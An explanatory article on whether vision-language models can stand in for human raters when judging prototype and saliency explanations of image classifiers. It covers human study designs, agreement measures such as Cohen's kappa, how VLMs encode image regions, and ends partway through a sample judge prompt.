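# Whether vision-language models can replace human raters when judging explanations of image classifiers

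## What do human raters judge, and how is agreement with them measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as 200 species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and their millions of learned numbers give a person no readable reason for any particular answer. Researchers therefore build methods that attach an explanation to the answer, usually a highlighted area of the photograph or a comparison with photographs from the training data. Researchers usually test whether these explanations mean anything to a person by paying people, often crowdworkers on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to look at them and answer questions.

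Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, could answer the same questions. A VLM prompted to give the rating that a human rater would otherwise give is a *model judge*. Saving money is only a small part of its appeal. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, puts the cost of one study with 50 participants at $70 and identifies the time and expertise needed to design a study and build its interface as the real obstacles. A model judge removes the need to recruit participants and wait for their answers, but someone still has to decide what to ask, and the model's answers are useful only if they match the ones people would have given.

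### Saliency maps, concepts and prototypes

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the input photograph. Warm colours mark the areas that counted most towards the classifier's answer, which for a sparrow might be the head and one wing. The map doesn't show which feature of an area mattered, so the classifier could have relied on the wing's colour, its stripes or its outline.

Concept explanations attribute a classifier's output to visual properties, called concepts, such as a striped wing. They often present a concept as a handful of image snippets that should share the property. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments, runs them through a trained classifier and groups those that produce similar internal values. The viewer then has to work out what the segments in a group have in common. *ConEx* (2026) reports a test of this with 58 participants, who saw a photograph with one concept highlighted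 next to five candidate concepts from the same class. The researchers also compared the participants' verbal descriptions, reasoning that different people should describe a clear concept in similar words.

Prototype explanations rest on a comparison. A prototype is a stored region of a training image, and the classifier matches it to some part of the new image, the activated region. The phrase "this looks like that" comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, who built the first widely used classifier of this type, ProtoPNet. It works in four steps:

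1. A neural network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one area of the picture.
2. For each prototype, ProtoPNet measures the squared distance *d*² between the prototype's own list of numbers and every cell of the grid.
3. It converts distance into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest score. A close match gives a high score.
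4. A weighted sum of the scores decides the species.

Each bird species has ten prototypes, for 2,000 in all. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The explanation shows the photographed head beside the clay-colored sparrow prototype, as the reason for classifying the bird as that species is that the two heads look alike.

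An explanation of the form "this looks like that" fails if the two regions do not look alike to the viewer, however well the classifier performs. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out that a match does not specify whether shape, colour or texture produced it. Researchers have therefore asked raters about similarity in different ways. Participants in *ProDG* (2026) rated the visual similarity of a prototype and an image from 1 to 5. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 Mechanical Turk workers said what kind of similarity linked a highlighted region to a generated image, choosing from shape, colour, texture, material, context, "several elements" and "none".

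### What pictures alone can tell a rater

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Their argument is about language systems but applies unchanged to images. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because a person who already knew what the model computed would not need one. A rater's opinion therefore measures plausibility.

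Measuring whether explanations help people, for instance whether users spot more of the system's mistakes, does not avoid this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although no highlight has anything to do with how the system reached its answer.

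*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows that the output of an edge detector closely resembles some saliency maps, even though an edge detector only marks sharp transitions in a picture and has no access to any classifier. A rater who saw both would have no grounds for preferring one. To tell them apart, a researcher can scramble the classifier's learned weights and check whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

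Prototype classifiers seem to be an exception, since the similarity scores in the explanation are the same numbers that decide the class. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, therefore call the reasoning of such models correct by design, but they note that the picture of a prototype may not faithfully represent the list of numbers behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. The two positions differ mostly in what they take the explanation to mean. If it means only that two lists of numbers are close, it is true by construction, but viewers receive the further claim that two bird heads look alike and that this is why the model chose the class.

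*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, recommends five checks that make the division of labour concrete:

- switch off the prototype part of the model and see how much the prediction changes;
- remove the highlighted region and see whether the similarity score drops;
- remove the prototype and see whether the prediction changes;
- have experts check whether the prototype is clinically meaningful;
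- test whether clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

The first three require access to the classifier, and neither a human nor a VLM rater can replace them by looking at pictures. Only the last two require people. The survey found just two studies in its field that had tested explanations on people, one with a medical student and a non-expert, and the other with ten clinicians.

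### The gap between classifier similarity and human similarity

Similarity ratings are important because they test whether image regions that are close together inside the classifier also look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) stated this requirement as an equivalence, in which a ProtoPNet scores two regions as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They then produced counterexamples to both directions of the equivalence.

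In their first experiment, they added noise too faint for a person to notice to correctly classified bird photographs, tuned to make a chosen prototype match the wrong part of the image. A ProtoPNet that had matched a head prototype to the bird's head now matched it to the stomach, with an even higher score, and still predicted the correct species. In the second experiment, they compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves artefacts that people barely see. Test photographs of those species scored high against their prototypes when compressed, but much lower when uncompressed. The artefacts had contributed to the high scores, which an explanation that displays a piece of the bird cannot show.

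These cases were engineered, although the second is realistic because mixed image sources are common. Kim and colleagues measured the gap on ordinary images in their HIVE project, which ran 19 Mechanical Turk studies with 50 participants each. The studies covered two heatmap methods and two prototype classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree (which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree). Participants rated the similarity of each prototype match. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the classifier's own scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two versions of the task, neither statistically significant. A correlation of −0.52 with the reported p-value of 0.12 implies only about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence either way.

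HIVE's main tasks asked participants about the classifier's prediction. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet explanations for birds, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that an explanation inclines people to accept the prediction. A model that perfectly reproduced human ratings in such a task would also reproduce this bias. In the distinction task, participants saw four explanations for one photograph, with class names hidden, and picked the one for the correct class. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, where guessing gives 25%. Researchers still use agreement tasks. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes one on bird images in which participants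 see the explanation without the prediction.

### The fullest human baseline for prototype explanations

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, tried to improve on HIVE and made six criticisms of it. HIVE covered only two prototype classifiers and one dataset. It asked for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when raters don't agree on what each step on the scale means. It assumed that each prototype made sense by itself, although some highlight a patch of background. It hid the activation values and sorted prototypes by class, unlike the classifiers themselves. It drew rectangles around matched regions, which can include part of a bird when the classifier responded only to the branch behind it. It also scored participants on bird classes they had no reason to know.

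The last complaint is debatable. Kim and colleagues chose birds because laypeople cannot rely on prior knowledge and have to use the explanation. The objections to rectangles and rating scales are stronger. Davoodi and colleagues acted on both by outlining the area where activation exceeded 70% and replacing the scales with choices.

They trained six part-prototype classifiers (ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, SPARROW, ProtoTree, TesNet and ProtoPool) and added ACE, the concept method described above, as a baseline. The images came from three datasets: 200 bird species, 196 car models, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. Raters needed to know what a bird is but didn't need to distinguish between sparrow species.

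The quality controls in the two image-comparison tasks matter because any noise they let through also affects a model judge. Mechanical Turk workers first had to answer all seven items of a qualification test correctly. They then received batches of ten items, two of which were validation items with known answers. Davoodi and colleagues excluded workers who failed these. Three different workers received each batch.

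In the prototype-quality task, a worker saw two prototypes from different methods and picked the better one. A good highlighted region was supposed to contain only identifying parts of the subject. In the similarity task, a worker saw two pairs of images and picked the pair whose marked regions were "conceptually closer". Each pair showed a prototype and the region it activated on a new photograph. The instructions gave a cat's face and a cat's paws as an example of regions that differ. ACE doesn't make such matches, so each of its pairs was two snippets from the same concept. Each of these tasks ran first as a forced choice, then again with "Both" and "None" as added answers. In a final task, workers guessed the classifier's decision from its explanation.

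| Method | Better prototype, forced choice (%) | Acceptable prototype, "Both"/"None" allowed (%) | More similar pair, forced choice (%) | Similar pair, "Both"/"None" allowed (%) | Decision guessed correctly (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TesNet | 73.26 | 95.18 | 71.88 | 42.98 | 92.86 |
| ProtoPNet | 51.65 | 65.50 | 64.47 | 40.41 | 96.01 |
| ProtoTree | 63.64 | 89.56 | 51.93 | 34.97 | not tested |
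| ProtoPool | 47.41 | 61.11 | 48.25 | 31.71 | 48.77 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.04 | 60.26 | 46.12 | 35.03 | 89.92 |
| SPARROW | 38.69 | 51.79 | 43.89 | 36.74 | 85.40 |
| ACE | 37.64 | 53.25 | 22.63 | 30.56 | not tested |

### Why the answer format changes the conclusion

Over 1,156 forced-choice comparisons of similarity, workers preferred TesNet's pair 71.88% of the time and ProtoPNet's 64.47%. When workers could also answer "Both" or "None", over 1,984 comparisons, the rates were 42.98% and 40.41%, so even the best method in the study produced matches that people accepted less than half the time. The higher forced-choice rates therefore don't show that people found most of TesNet's matches convincing.

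The forced choice could not have revealed this, because every comparison has exactly one winner and the average across methods must be near 50% however good or bad the matches are. TesNet's rate of 71.88% means that it usually beat its rivals, but it doesn't show whether TesNet or its rivals were any good. The added answers let workers reject every option, and the average fell to about 36%. They also let workers accept a method that would have lost the forced choice, and ACE rose from 22.63% to 30.56%. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 49 points to 12.

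In the prototype-quality task, the same change raised the scores. TesNet rose from 73.26% (1,104 pairs) to 95.18% (1,304 pairs), and raters accepted a little over half of the prototypes from even the lowest-scoring method. So people mostly understood what the prototypes showed but mostly did not see the likeness between a prototype and its match. The forced-choice results for the two tasks were fairly similar and hid this contrast.

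Davoodi and colleagues explain the weak matches by noting that a classifier only needs the new image to lie closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, which can happen without any real likeness. They trained a TesNet with just seven prototypes on the cat and dog images, and it reached about 88% accuracy even though the similarity between prototypes and activated regions was very low.

The answer format matters even more when a VLM gives the answers, since it may use a middle option differently from people. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) contains a small example from a different task, in which raters compared the strength of cultural values in 60 pairs of generated images. The human majority answered "About the same" for 30 pairs, while the majority of three VLM judges did so for 5. On the 30 pairs where the human majority picked an image, the VLM majority picked the same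 one 22 times. A researcher who had left out the tie option or discarded the ties would have seen only this fairly good agreement, and not the difference in how often people and VLMs chose a tie.

The high scores on the decision-guessing task should be read cautiously. Across 607 explanation sets, workers guessed ProtoPNet's decision correctly 96.01% of the time and ProtoPool's 48.77%. Each set listed the ten most activated prototypes with a relative confidence and a class number. Davoodi and colleagues kept only the images for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the full classifier's decision, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. A worker could do well by noting which class number appeared most often near the top of the list, without comparing any images. This would explain how workers could guess decisions so well while accepting so few of the underlying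 prototype matches. The shortcut doesn't work for ProtoPool, because its prototypes belong to several classes at once. A later prediction task, in *AtomEx* (2026), used another kind of explanation and produced much lower scores. Its 30 participants matched a classifier's yes-or-no answer on 60.4% of photographs, where guessing gives 50%.

### Four measures of agreement

To say that a model judge matches raters like these, one needs a number, and the common choices answer different questions.

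*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It does not correct for agreement by chance. Workers in the similarity task rejected roughly 69% of ACE's pairs, so a judge that rejected every pair would match about 69% of the human answers for that method.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

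κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Take a constructed example. People and a model judge each label 100 pairs of image regions as similar or dissimilar.

| | Judge: similar | Judge: dissimilar | Total |
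| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: similar | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| People: dissimilar | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 35 = 70 pairs, so percent agreement is 70%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both labels would be "similar" for 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of pairs and "dissimilar" for 0.60 × 0.40 = 24%, so chance agreement is 48%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.42. A judge that labeled every pair "dissimilar" would agree on 60% of pairs and have a kappa of 0.

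Neither agreement nor kappa shows that the judge is biased toward calling pairs similar. It calls 60% of the pairs similar, while people call 40% similar. A second judge might also err on 30 pairs, but evenly, with 15 wrongly called similar and 15 wrongly called dissimilar. Its agreement is also 70%, and its kappa is lower, at about 0.38, because its chance agreement is 52%. Yet it reports the same 40% similarity rate as people, so someone who picked the judge with the higher kappa would get the wrong rate. This matters for explanations of classifiers because the main results are rates of this kind, and the seven methods in the "Both"/"None" similarity task lie within 12 points of each other. If the judge overstated similarity by 20 points for every method, the ranking would stay the same, but the overall conclusion would change from mostly dissimilar to mostly similar. If the overstatement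 varied by method, the ranking would also be unreliable.

People also often quote kappa next to an agreement figure computed on different items, which can be misleading. Norman and colleagues tested 21 text-only judges on pairs of chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, matched 84.9% of the human verdicts and had a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to kappa's correction for chance, but their agreement figure leaves out every item that people called a tie. With two equally common answers, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, so the handling of ties probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

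*Rank correlation* (usually Spearman's) measures how similarly two raters order the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, the two similarity columns of Davoodi and colleagues have a rank correlation of 0.68. TesNet and ProtoPNet lead both columns and ACE is last in both, but SPARROW rises from sixth place to third and ProtoTree drops from third to fifth. The correlation does not reflect the fall in the average from 50% to 36%, because it depends only on order. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning with its own model judge, points out a similar limit of correlations in general. A judge that is always too strict by a fixed amount can correlate highly with people and still give scores far from theirs. *BenGER*'s remedy is to report the average size of the error as well.

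*Intraclass correlation* is suited to cases where several people rate items on a scale. It estimates what share of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters and noise. It can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of a panel, and the value for the panel is always higher. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), 30 people rated whether two images of an object could share a made-up name. With three ratings per pair, the intraclass correlation for the average was 0.80, which the standard conversion puts at about 0.57 for a single rater. The value also depends on the items chosen, because the same raters will agree more on a mix of obvious matches and obvious mismatches than on a set of close calls. The measure describes only how consistent the ratings are, so even a high value doesn't show that they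 capture what the researcher had in mind.

### Agreement among people as the yardstick

None of these numbers has a fixed pass mark. Human raters disagree about whether two regions look alike, and when three people split two to one, the majority label reflects a narrow vote rather than a fact about the images. No judge can be expected to match every such label. A reasonable standard is for the judge to agree with people about as well as they agree with one another.

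In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), two experts and an automatic scoring method assessed 100 explanations written by VLMs, which is again a different task from rating explanations of classifiers. On visual fidelity, the automatic scores reached a kappa of 0.51 and 0.49 with the two experts, well below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.68. On contrastiveness, the automatic scores reached only 0.44 and 0.39, but this was close to the experts' own agreement of 0.46.

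A VLM's agreement with humans should be compared with human agreement measured the same way. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, pairs of human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.30, and the best VLM judge, a version of Google's Gemini, also had a kappa of 0.30 with the human majority. These equal scores don't show that the judge matches a human annotator, because a majority label is steadier than one person's answer, and a typical annotator would probably score above 0.30 against a majority of the others. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies labels on generated images, compares the VLM's agreement with individual annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. The two were about equal in four of the five experiments that had three annotators. However, in a separate experiment with one annotator, the VLM reported that a reflection had disappeared in 16 of 85 images, while the person reported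 this in 44, so the bias in the constructed example also appears in real data.

In their study of prototype explanations, Davoodi and colleagues gave each batch to three people to measure their agreement, but the article reports no agreement coefficient. They published the anonymised answers, so others could calculate one.

An average over all items can mislead too. *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns that a single overall correlation between human and machine labels can hide the machine's errors when the human labels are uncertain, and proposes grouping items by how much the raters disagreed. A judge that fails on pairs where all three raters agreed has a worse problem than one that fails on split votes, but both may have the same overall figure.

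Measured agreement also depends on which people serve as raters. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one text-only judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with those of the rest of the group, so carelessness does not explain the difference. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The two groups were consistently rating different things. Narayanan could not identify the cause, and the experts had also followed a different procedure, which included a second round in which they saw each other's scores. For judgements of image similarity, the human baseline consists of crowdworkers who passed a short test. Matching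 them would show that a model judge answers as they do, but an ornithologist or a radiologist might judge the same pairs differently.

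## How does a vision-language model judge whether two image regions look alike?

Researchers began replacing human raters of images with formulas several years before VLMs could do the job. Most of these formulas compare image embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network computes from images. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A VLM also starts by turning images into lists of numbers, but it accepts written instructions and answers in words. Researchers tested several of the older methods against large collections of human answers and found where they fail.

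### Formulas in place of people

In an early comparison, an automatic test failed to reproduce the human ranking of saliency methods. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) tested three methods on photographs of angry and happy faces. The 62 participants saw only the pixels that a method marked as most important, starting with 5% of the picture and ending with 60%. They named the emotion most accurately with guided backpropagation, less accurately with layer-wise relevance propagation and least accurately with the plain gradient. The researchers then fed the same masked images to the emotion classifier and ranked the methods by the classifier's errors. This produced no clear ranking, and in some conditions the plain gradient came out best.

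The experiment used only ten photographs, and the classifier was poor even on whole faces, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.59. Its errors also measure how it copes with missing pixels, and nobody had designed it to imitate human perception. The result is a good reason not to assume that a number computed without people will track their judgements, but it doesn't rule out that one could.

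Later researchers imitated the human task. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied units, which are individual neurons or channels in a vision network. A participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it strongly. The share of correct answers was the unit's interpretability score. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. Their published answers gave other researchers a target for automatic methods.

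*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used these answers to test a simulated participant. This approach is called in-silico psychophysics, after psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. The simulation picked the new image closest to any one of the nine strongly activating images, using LPIPS, which measures the distance between the internal values that two images produce in a pretrained network. For early layers of the network ResNet-50, its choices matched human ones with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the match was worse in later layers. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures and later ones to things such as dogs or trucks, so LPIPS probably captured shared texture but missed shared meaning.

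A better similarity measure closed most of this gap. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), used DreamSim, an embedding-based measure that its developers had tuned on human similarity judgements. Their Machine Interpretability Score estimates the probability of choosing correctly in one trial as

*p* = σ(α × {[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]})

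Here *q*⁺ is the new image that activates the unit strongly and *q*⁻ the one that doesn't. *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the sets of strongly and weakly activating examples, and *s* is the average similarity between an image and a set. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and α controls how quickly confidence grows. The researchers fitted α on 5% of the human-scored units and averaged *p* over 20 trials per unit.

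Across units, the score correlated 0.80 with the human results, and noise in the human data would limit any method to an estimated 0.82 or so. A new experiment with 236 participants then tested the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, chosen from units nobody had tested before. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, since the predictions came before the human answers.

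Still, an automatic method that reproduces human answers also reproduces any flaw in the question. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found such a flaw in this forced-choice task. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, because they could still rule out the wrong image by working out what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher than ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%, but it scores lower once each network's baseline is subtracted. The formula above can also succeed by elimination, because it includes similarity to *E*⁻.

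The monosemanticity score avoids the forced choice and measures how much a feature's images resemble one another. It was designed for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal values as a combination of many features with only a few active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines the score in three steps:

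1. A separate network, DINOv2, computes an embedding of every image in a large collection.
2. The cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings measures how alike the two images are.
3. The score averages these similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

To check the score, the researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single concept. The study had 1,000 questions, 71 participants and three answers per question. The majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The overall figure is for differences spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. On a set of mostly close comparisons, agreement would be little better than chance.

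*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) similarly uses embeddings to measure how clear a concept's examples are, whether they mix several meanings, and how similar two concepts are. It also compares these measures with human perception in user studies.

Each of these formulas measures similarity in a fixed way. A researcher can ask a VLM to compare two birds' bills and ignore the plumage, but can't give DreamSim that instruction. The two approaches can also produce quite different scores. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2026) compared similarity scores from the 2026 VLM Qwen3.5-397B with those from CLIP, a network that embeds images and text in a shared space. The rank correlation was 0.68 for pairs of flower photographs but only 0.28 for pairs of dog photographs. Without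 human ratings of the same pairs, we can't tell which model's scores are closer to human perception.

### From two photographs to a verdict

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, describe a common way of turning a language model into a VLM. Companies seldom publish the details of their largest models, so the design of a particular judge may differ. For two photographs and a question, the process runs as follows:

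1. Software resizes each photograph and divides it into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide.
2. A vision encoder converts the patches into embeddings.
3. A connector, usually a small network, converts each embedding into a visual token, a list of numbers in the format the language model uses for pieces of text.
4. The language model processes the visual tokens of both photographs together with the tokens of the instructions.
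5. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software reads the verdict from the result.

No step in this list is dedicated to comparing two regions. Any comparison takes place inside the language model and relies on whatever image information the earlier steps preserved.

The first step affects small regions most. If the software shrinks a square photograph from 1,000 to 336 pixels wide and cuts it into 14-pixel patches, the result is 24 × 24 = 576 patches. One cell of ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid covers 1/49 of the picture, or about 12 patches. Shrinking reduces the cell's width from about 143 pixels to 48, so the fine bars on a feather may merge into plain brown. If the researcher cuts the region out of the original photograph, the crop can fill all 576 patches. Enlarging a crop from the shrunken version adds patches but no detail. A model that accepts larger images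 loses less detail, but the region still gets the same share of the patches.

The encoder and the connector can lose information that survived the resizing. Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by pairing three language models with three encoders, and trained only the connectors, using detailed image captions. An AI judge based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then scored the VLMs' own captions out of 10. The average was 6.8 for the two encoders trained on images paired with text, and 4.4 for DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Although this tested only captioning, it shows that visual information is of limited use to the language model if the connector translates it badly. Training on captions also does little to make a connector preserve properties that people seldom describe, such as the exact spacing of stripes.

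*LATENTLENS* gives a partial view of the information in visual tokens. For each token, its method searches a large collection of captions for the words whose internal representations in the language model are most similar. GPT-5, released in 2025, judged that at least one of the top five words fitted the image for 68% of visual tokens, averaged over 15 VLMs. So most tokens carry something close to the meaning of a word. But a token that matches "striped" could come from a finely barred wing or a boldly banded one, and a judge of visual similarity has to tell them apart.

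A vision-language model can also rely on recognizing the objects instead of comparing the regions. If it identifies both birds as song sparrows, it can conclude that their breasts look alike without using much of the visual evidence. This is a particular risk with prototypes, because when a classifier is right, its best matches usually come from the correct species. The vision-language model would then give high ratings for correct classification rather than visible likeness.

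Information can also be lost after the model has finished its calculation, if only the most probable rating is kept. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a rating of 5, 0.35 to 6 and 0.25 to 7. The most probable rating is 5, but the probability-weighted average is 5.85. Ghiasvand and colleagues use this average, which separates pairs that would otherwise all receive a 5. Calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

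### Showing the judge where to look

A crop gives the region the most patches and removes the background, but it also removes clues to what the region is. Without them, a brown area could be part of a wing or a branch. Rectangular crops also include pixels outside the area the classifier responded to, a problem Davoodi and colleagues raised about human studies.

An outline on the whole photograph keeps the context and follows the activated region more closely. However, the region then gets few patches, and the outline becomes part of the picture, so two regions with the same yellow border share a feature unrelated to the birds. A heatmap laid over the photograph shows how strongly each area activated, but it changes the colours underneath, which makes it a bad choice for comparisons that depend on colour. Placing the heatmap beside the untouched photograph avoids this but requires an extra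 image. Colin and colleagues gave their human participants separate heatmaps of this kind.

*LATENTLENS* is a useful example because its GPT-5 judge assessed small image regions. A red box covered nine patches and spanned about an eighth of the image's width, and the judge decided which of five candidate words fitted the content. Krojer and colleagues tried showing the judge the photograph with the box drawn on it, both alone and with a crop of the boxed area. In the final prompt, they included both images but told the judge to rely on the crop only when something, such as lettering, was too small to see in the full image. They reached this version by refining the prompt, so it is a sensible starting point, though they did not measure whether it was the best option.

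They also compared candidate descriptions written as full sentences with single words. Full sentences gave less reliable verdicts because GPT-5 sometimes used the rest of the sentence to find connections that weren't there. Human annotators did not have this problem. With single words, the judge agreed with the human majority on 84.4% of 1,020 items, with a kappa of 0.68. The annotators were the researchers themselves, with an average of 1.8 per item. They were matching words to a region, which is a different task from judging whether two regions look alike, so the kappa doesn't measure how well the judge does the second task.

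Some researchers use a model judge without checking its ratings against human ones. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the activation maps of visual features and the consistency of each feature across images. They didn't tell the model which method had produced each feature, which prevents favouritism. But without human raters, the study can't show whether people would have preferred the same features.

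### What to ask, and in what form

A judge asked only "How similar are these?" must decide which features count. Two car photographs can show the same car model in different colours, or different car models against the same wall. Ghiasvand and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B score pairs of car photographs separately for car model, colour and lighting, pose, and background. They then trained versions of CLIP to reproduce each set of scores. On new photographs, the version trained on car-model scores correlated at 0.86 with the judge's car-model scores, but only 0.05 with its background scores. If the question doesn't name a criterion, the judge could combine several, and people may weigh them differently from the vision-language model.

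Their prompts for birds name a single attribute. The one for wing colour contains these instructions, in paraphrase:

- compare only the natural colours of the visible wing feathers, and roughly how much of the wing each covers;
- ignore species, bill shape, breast markings, pose, background and lighting;
- if part of a wing is hidden, judge what is visible and don't infer the colour from the species;
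- give 1 for completely different colours, 5 for some shared colours with substantial differences, and 9 for nearly identical colours and proportions;
- use the full range from 1 to 9, and reply with a single digit.

The prompt for bill shape follows the same pattern. It covers outline, curvature, taper, relative thickness and tip shape, and excludes bill colour and the size of the bill in the picture. Both prompts use whole photographs and name the body part to compare. This wouldn't work for many prototypes, because their regions may cover, for example, half a wing and some sky.

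Human labels provide an indirect check. The 2026 model Qwen3.8-27B scored about 44,700 pairs for each attribute, and the researchers trained one version of CLIP on each set of scores. They then tested how well each version found birds of other species that shared an attribute, according to existing human annotations. On a 100-point measure of search quality, the wing-colour version scored 38.6 for wing colour, compared with 34.6 for the original CLIP and about 35 for the versions trained on bill shape and breast pattern. The bill-shape and breast-pattern versions also did best on their own attributes. So the wording of the prompt changed what the judge compared. But the gains were only 2 to 4 points, and the human annotations listed the attributes of single birds, not people's ratings of how similar two wings looked.

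The instruction to use the full range of scores suits training because it encourages the judge to separate pairs that might otherwise get similar scores. It is harmful for estimating how many prototype matches people would accept, because a judge that has to spread its scores may give some 8s and 9s even if no pair is convincing. The researcher also needs human labels to set the cut-off score for acceptance.

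Raters can give a short description along with the score. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two model judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four generated images, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear the shared feature was from 1 to 4. Descriptions can expose false agreement, such as when one rater gives a 4 because all the images show beaks and another because they are all yellow. The humans, GPT and Gemini all scored the same one of three methods highest, but agreement on the best of three methods is weak evidence that they agreed on individual items.

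A forced choice between two pairs needs no similarity cut-off, but it lets a judge choose one pair only because the other is obviously wrong, as Colin and colleagues' participants did. The "Both" and "None" answers in Davoodi and colleagues' study avoid this. Asking about one pair at a time would be simpler, but the human raters in that study saw two pairs together, and the second pair may have influenced what they thought of the first. A judge that sees only one pair is doing a different task and could disagree with the human labels for that reason alone.

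### A prompt for the prototype task

The left column below is a complete prompt for the version of the human task with the options "Both" and "None". It is a constructed example that nobody has tested against human labels. The prompt doesn't mention prototypes or activated regions, since a rater doesn't need to know where the regions came from.

| Prompt | Reason for the line |
| --- | --- |
| You will see four photographs, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2. A1 and A2 form pair A. B1 and B2 form pair B. | People can see from the screen which images belong together. The model receives one long sequence of tokens and needs labels. |
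| A yellow outline marks one region in each photograph. After each photograph comes an enlarged crop of that region. | The outline keeps the context. A crop from the original file gives a small region more patches. |
| Use the photograph to see what the region is. Use the crop only for details too small to see in the photograph. | This follows the *LATENTLENS* prompt and makes it less likely that the model treats the crop as a separate item. |
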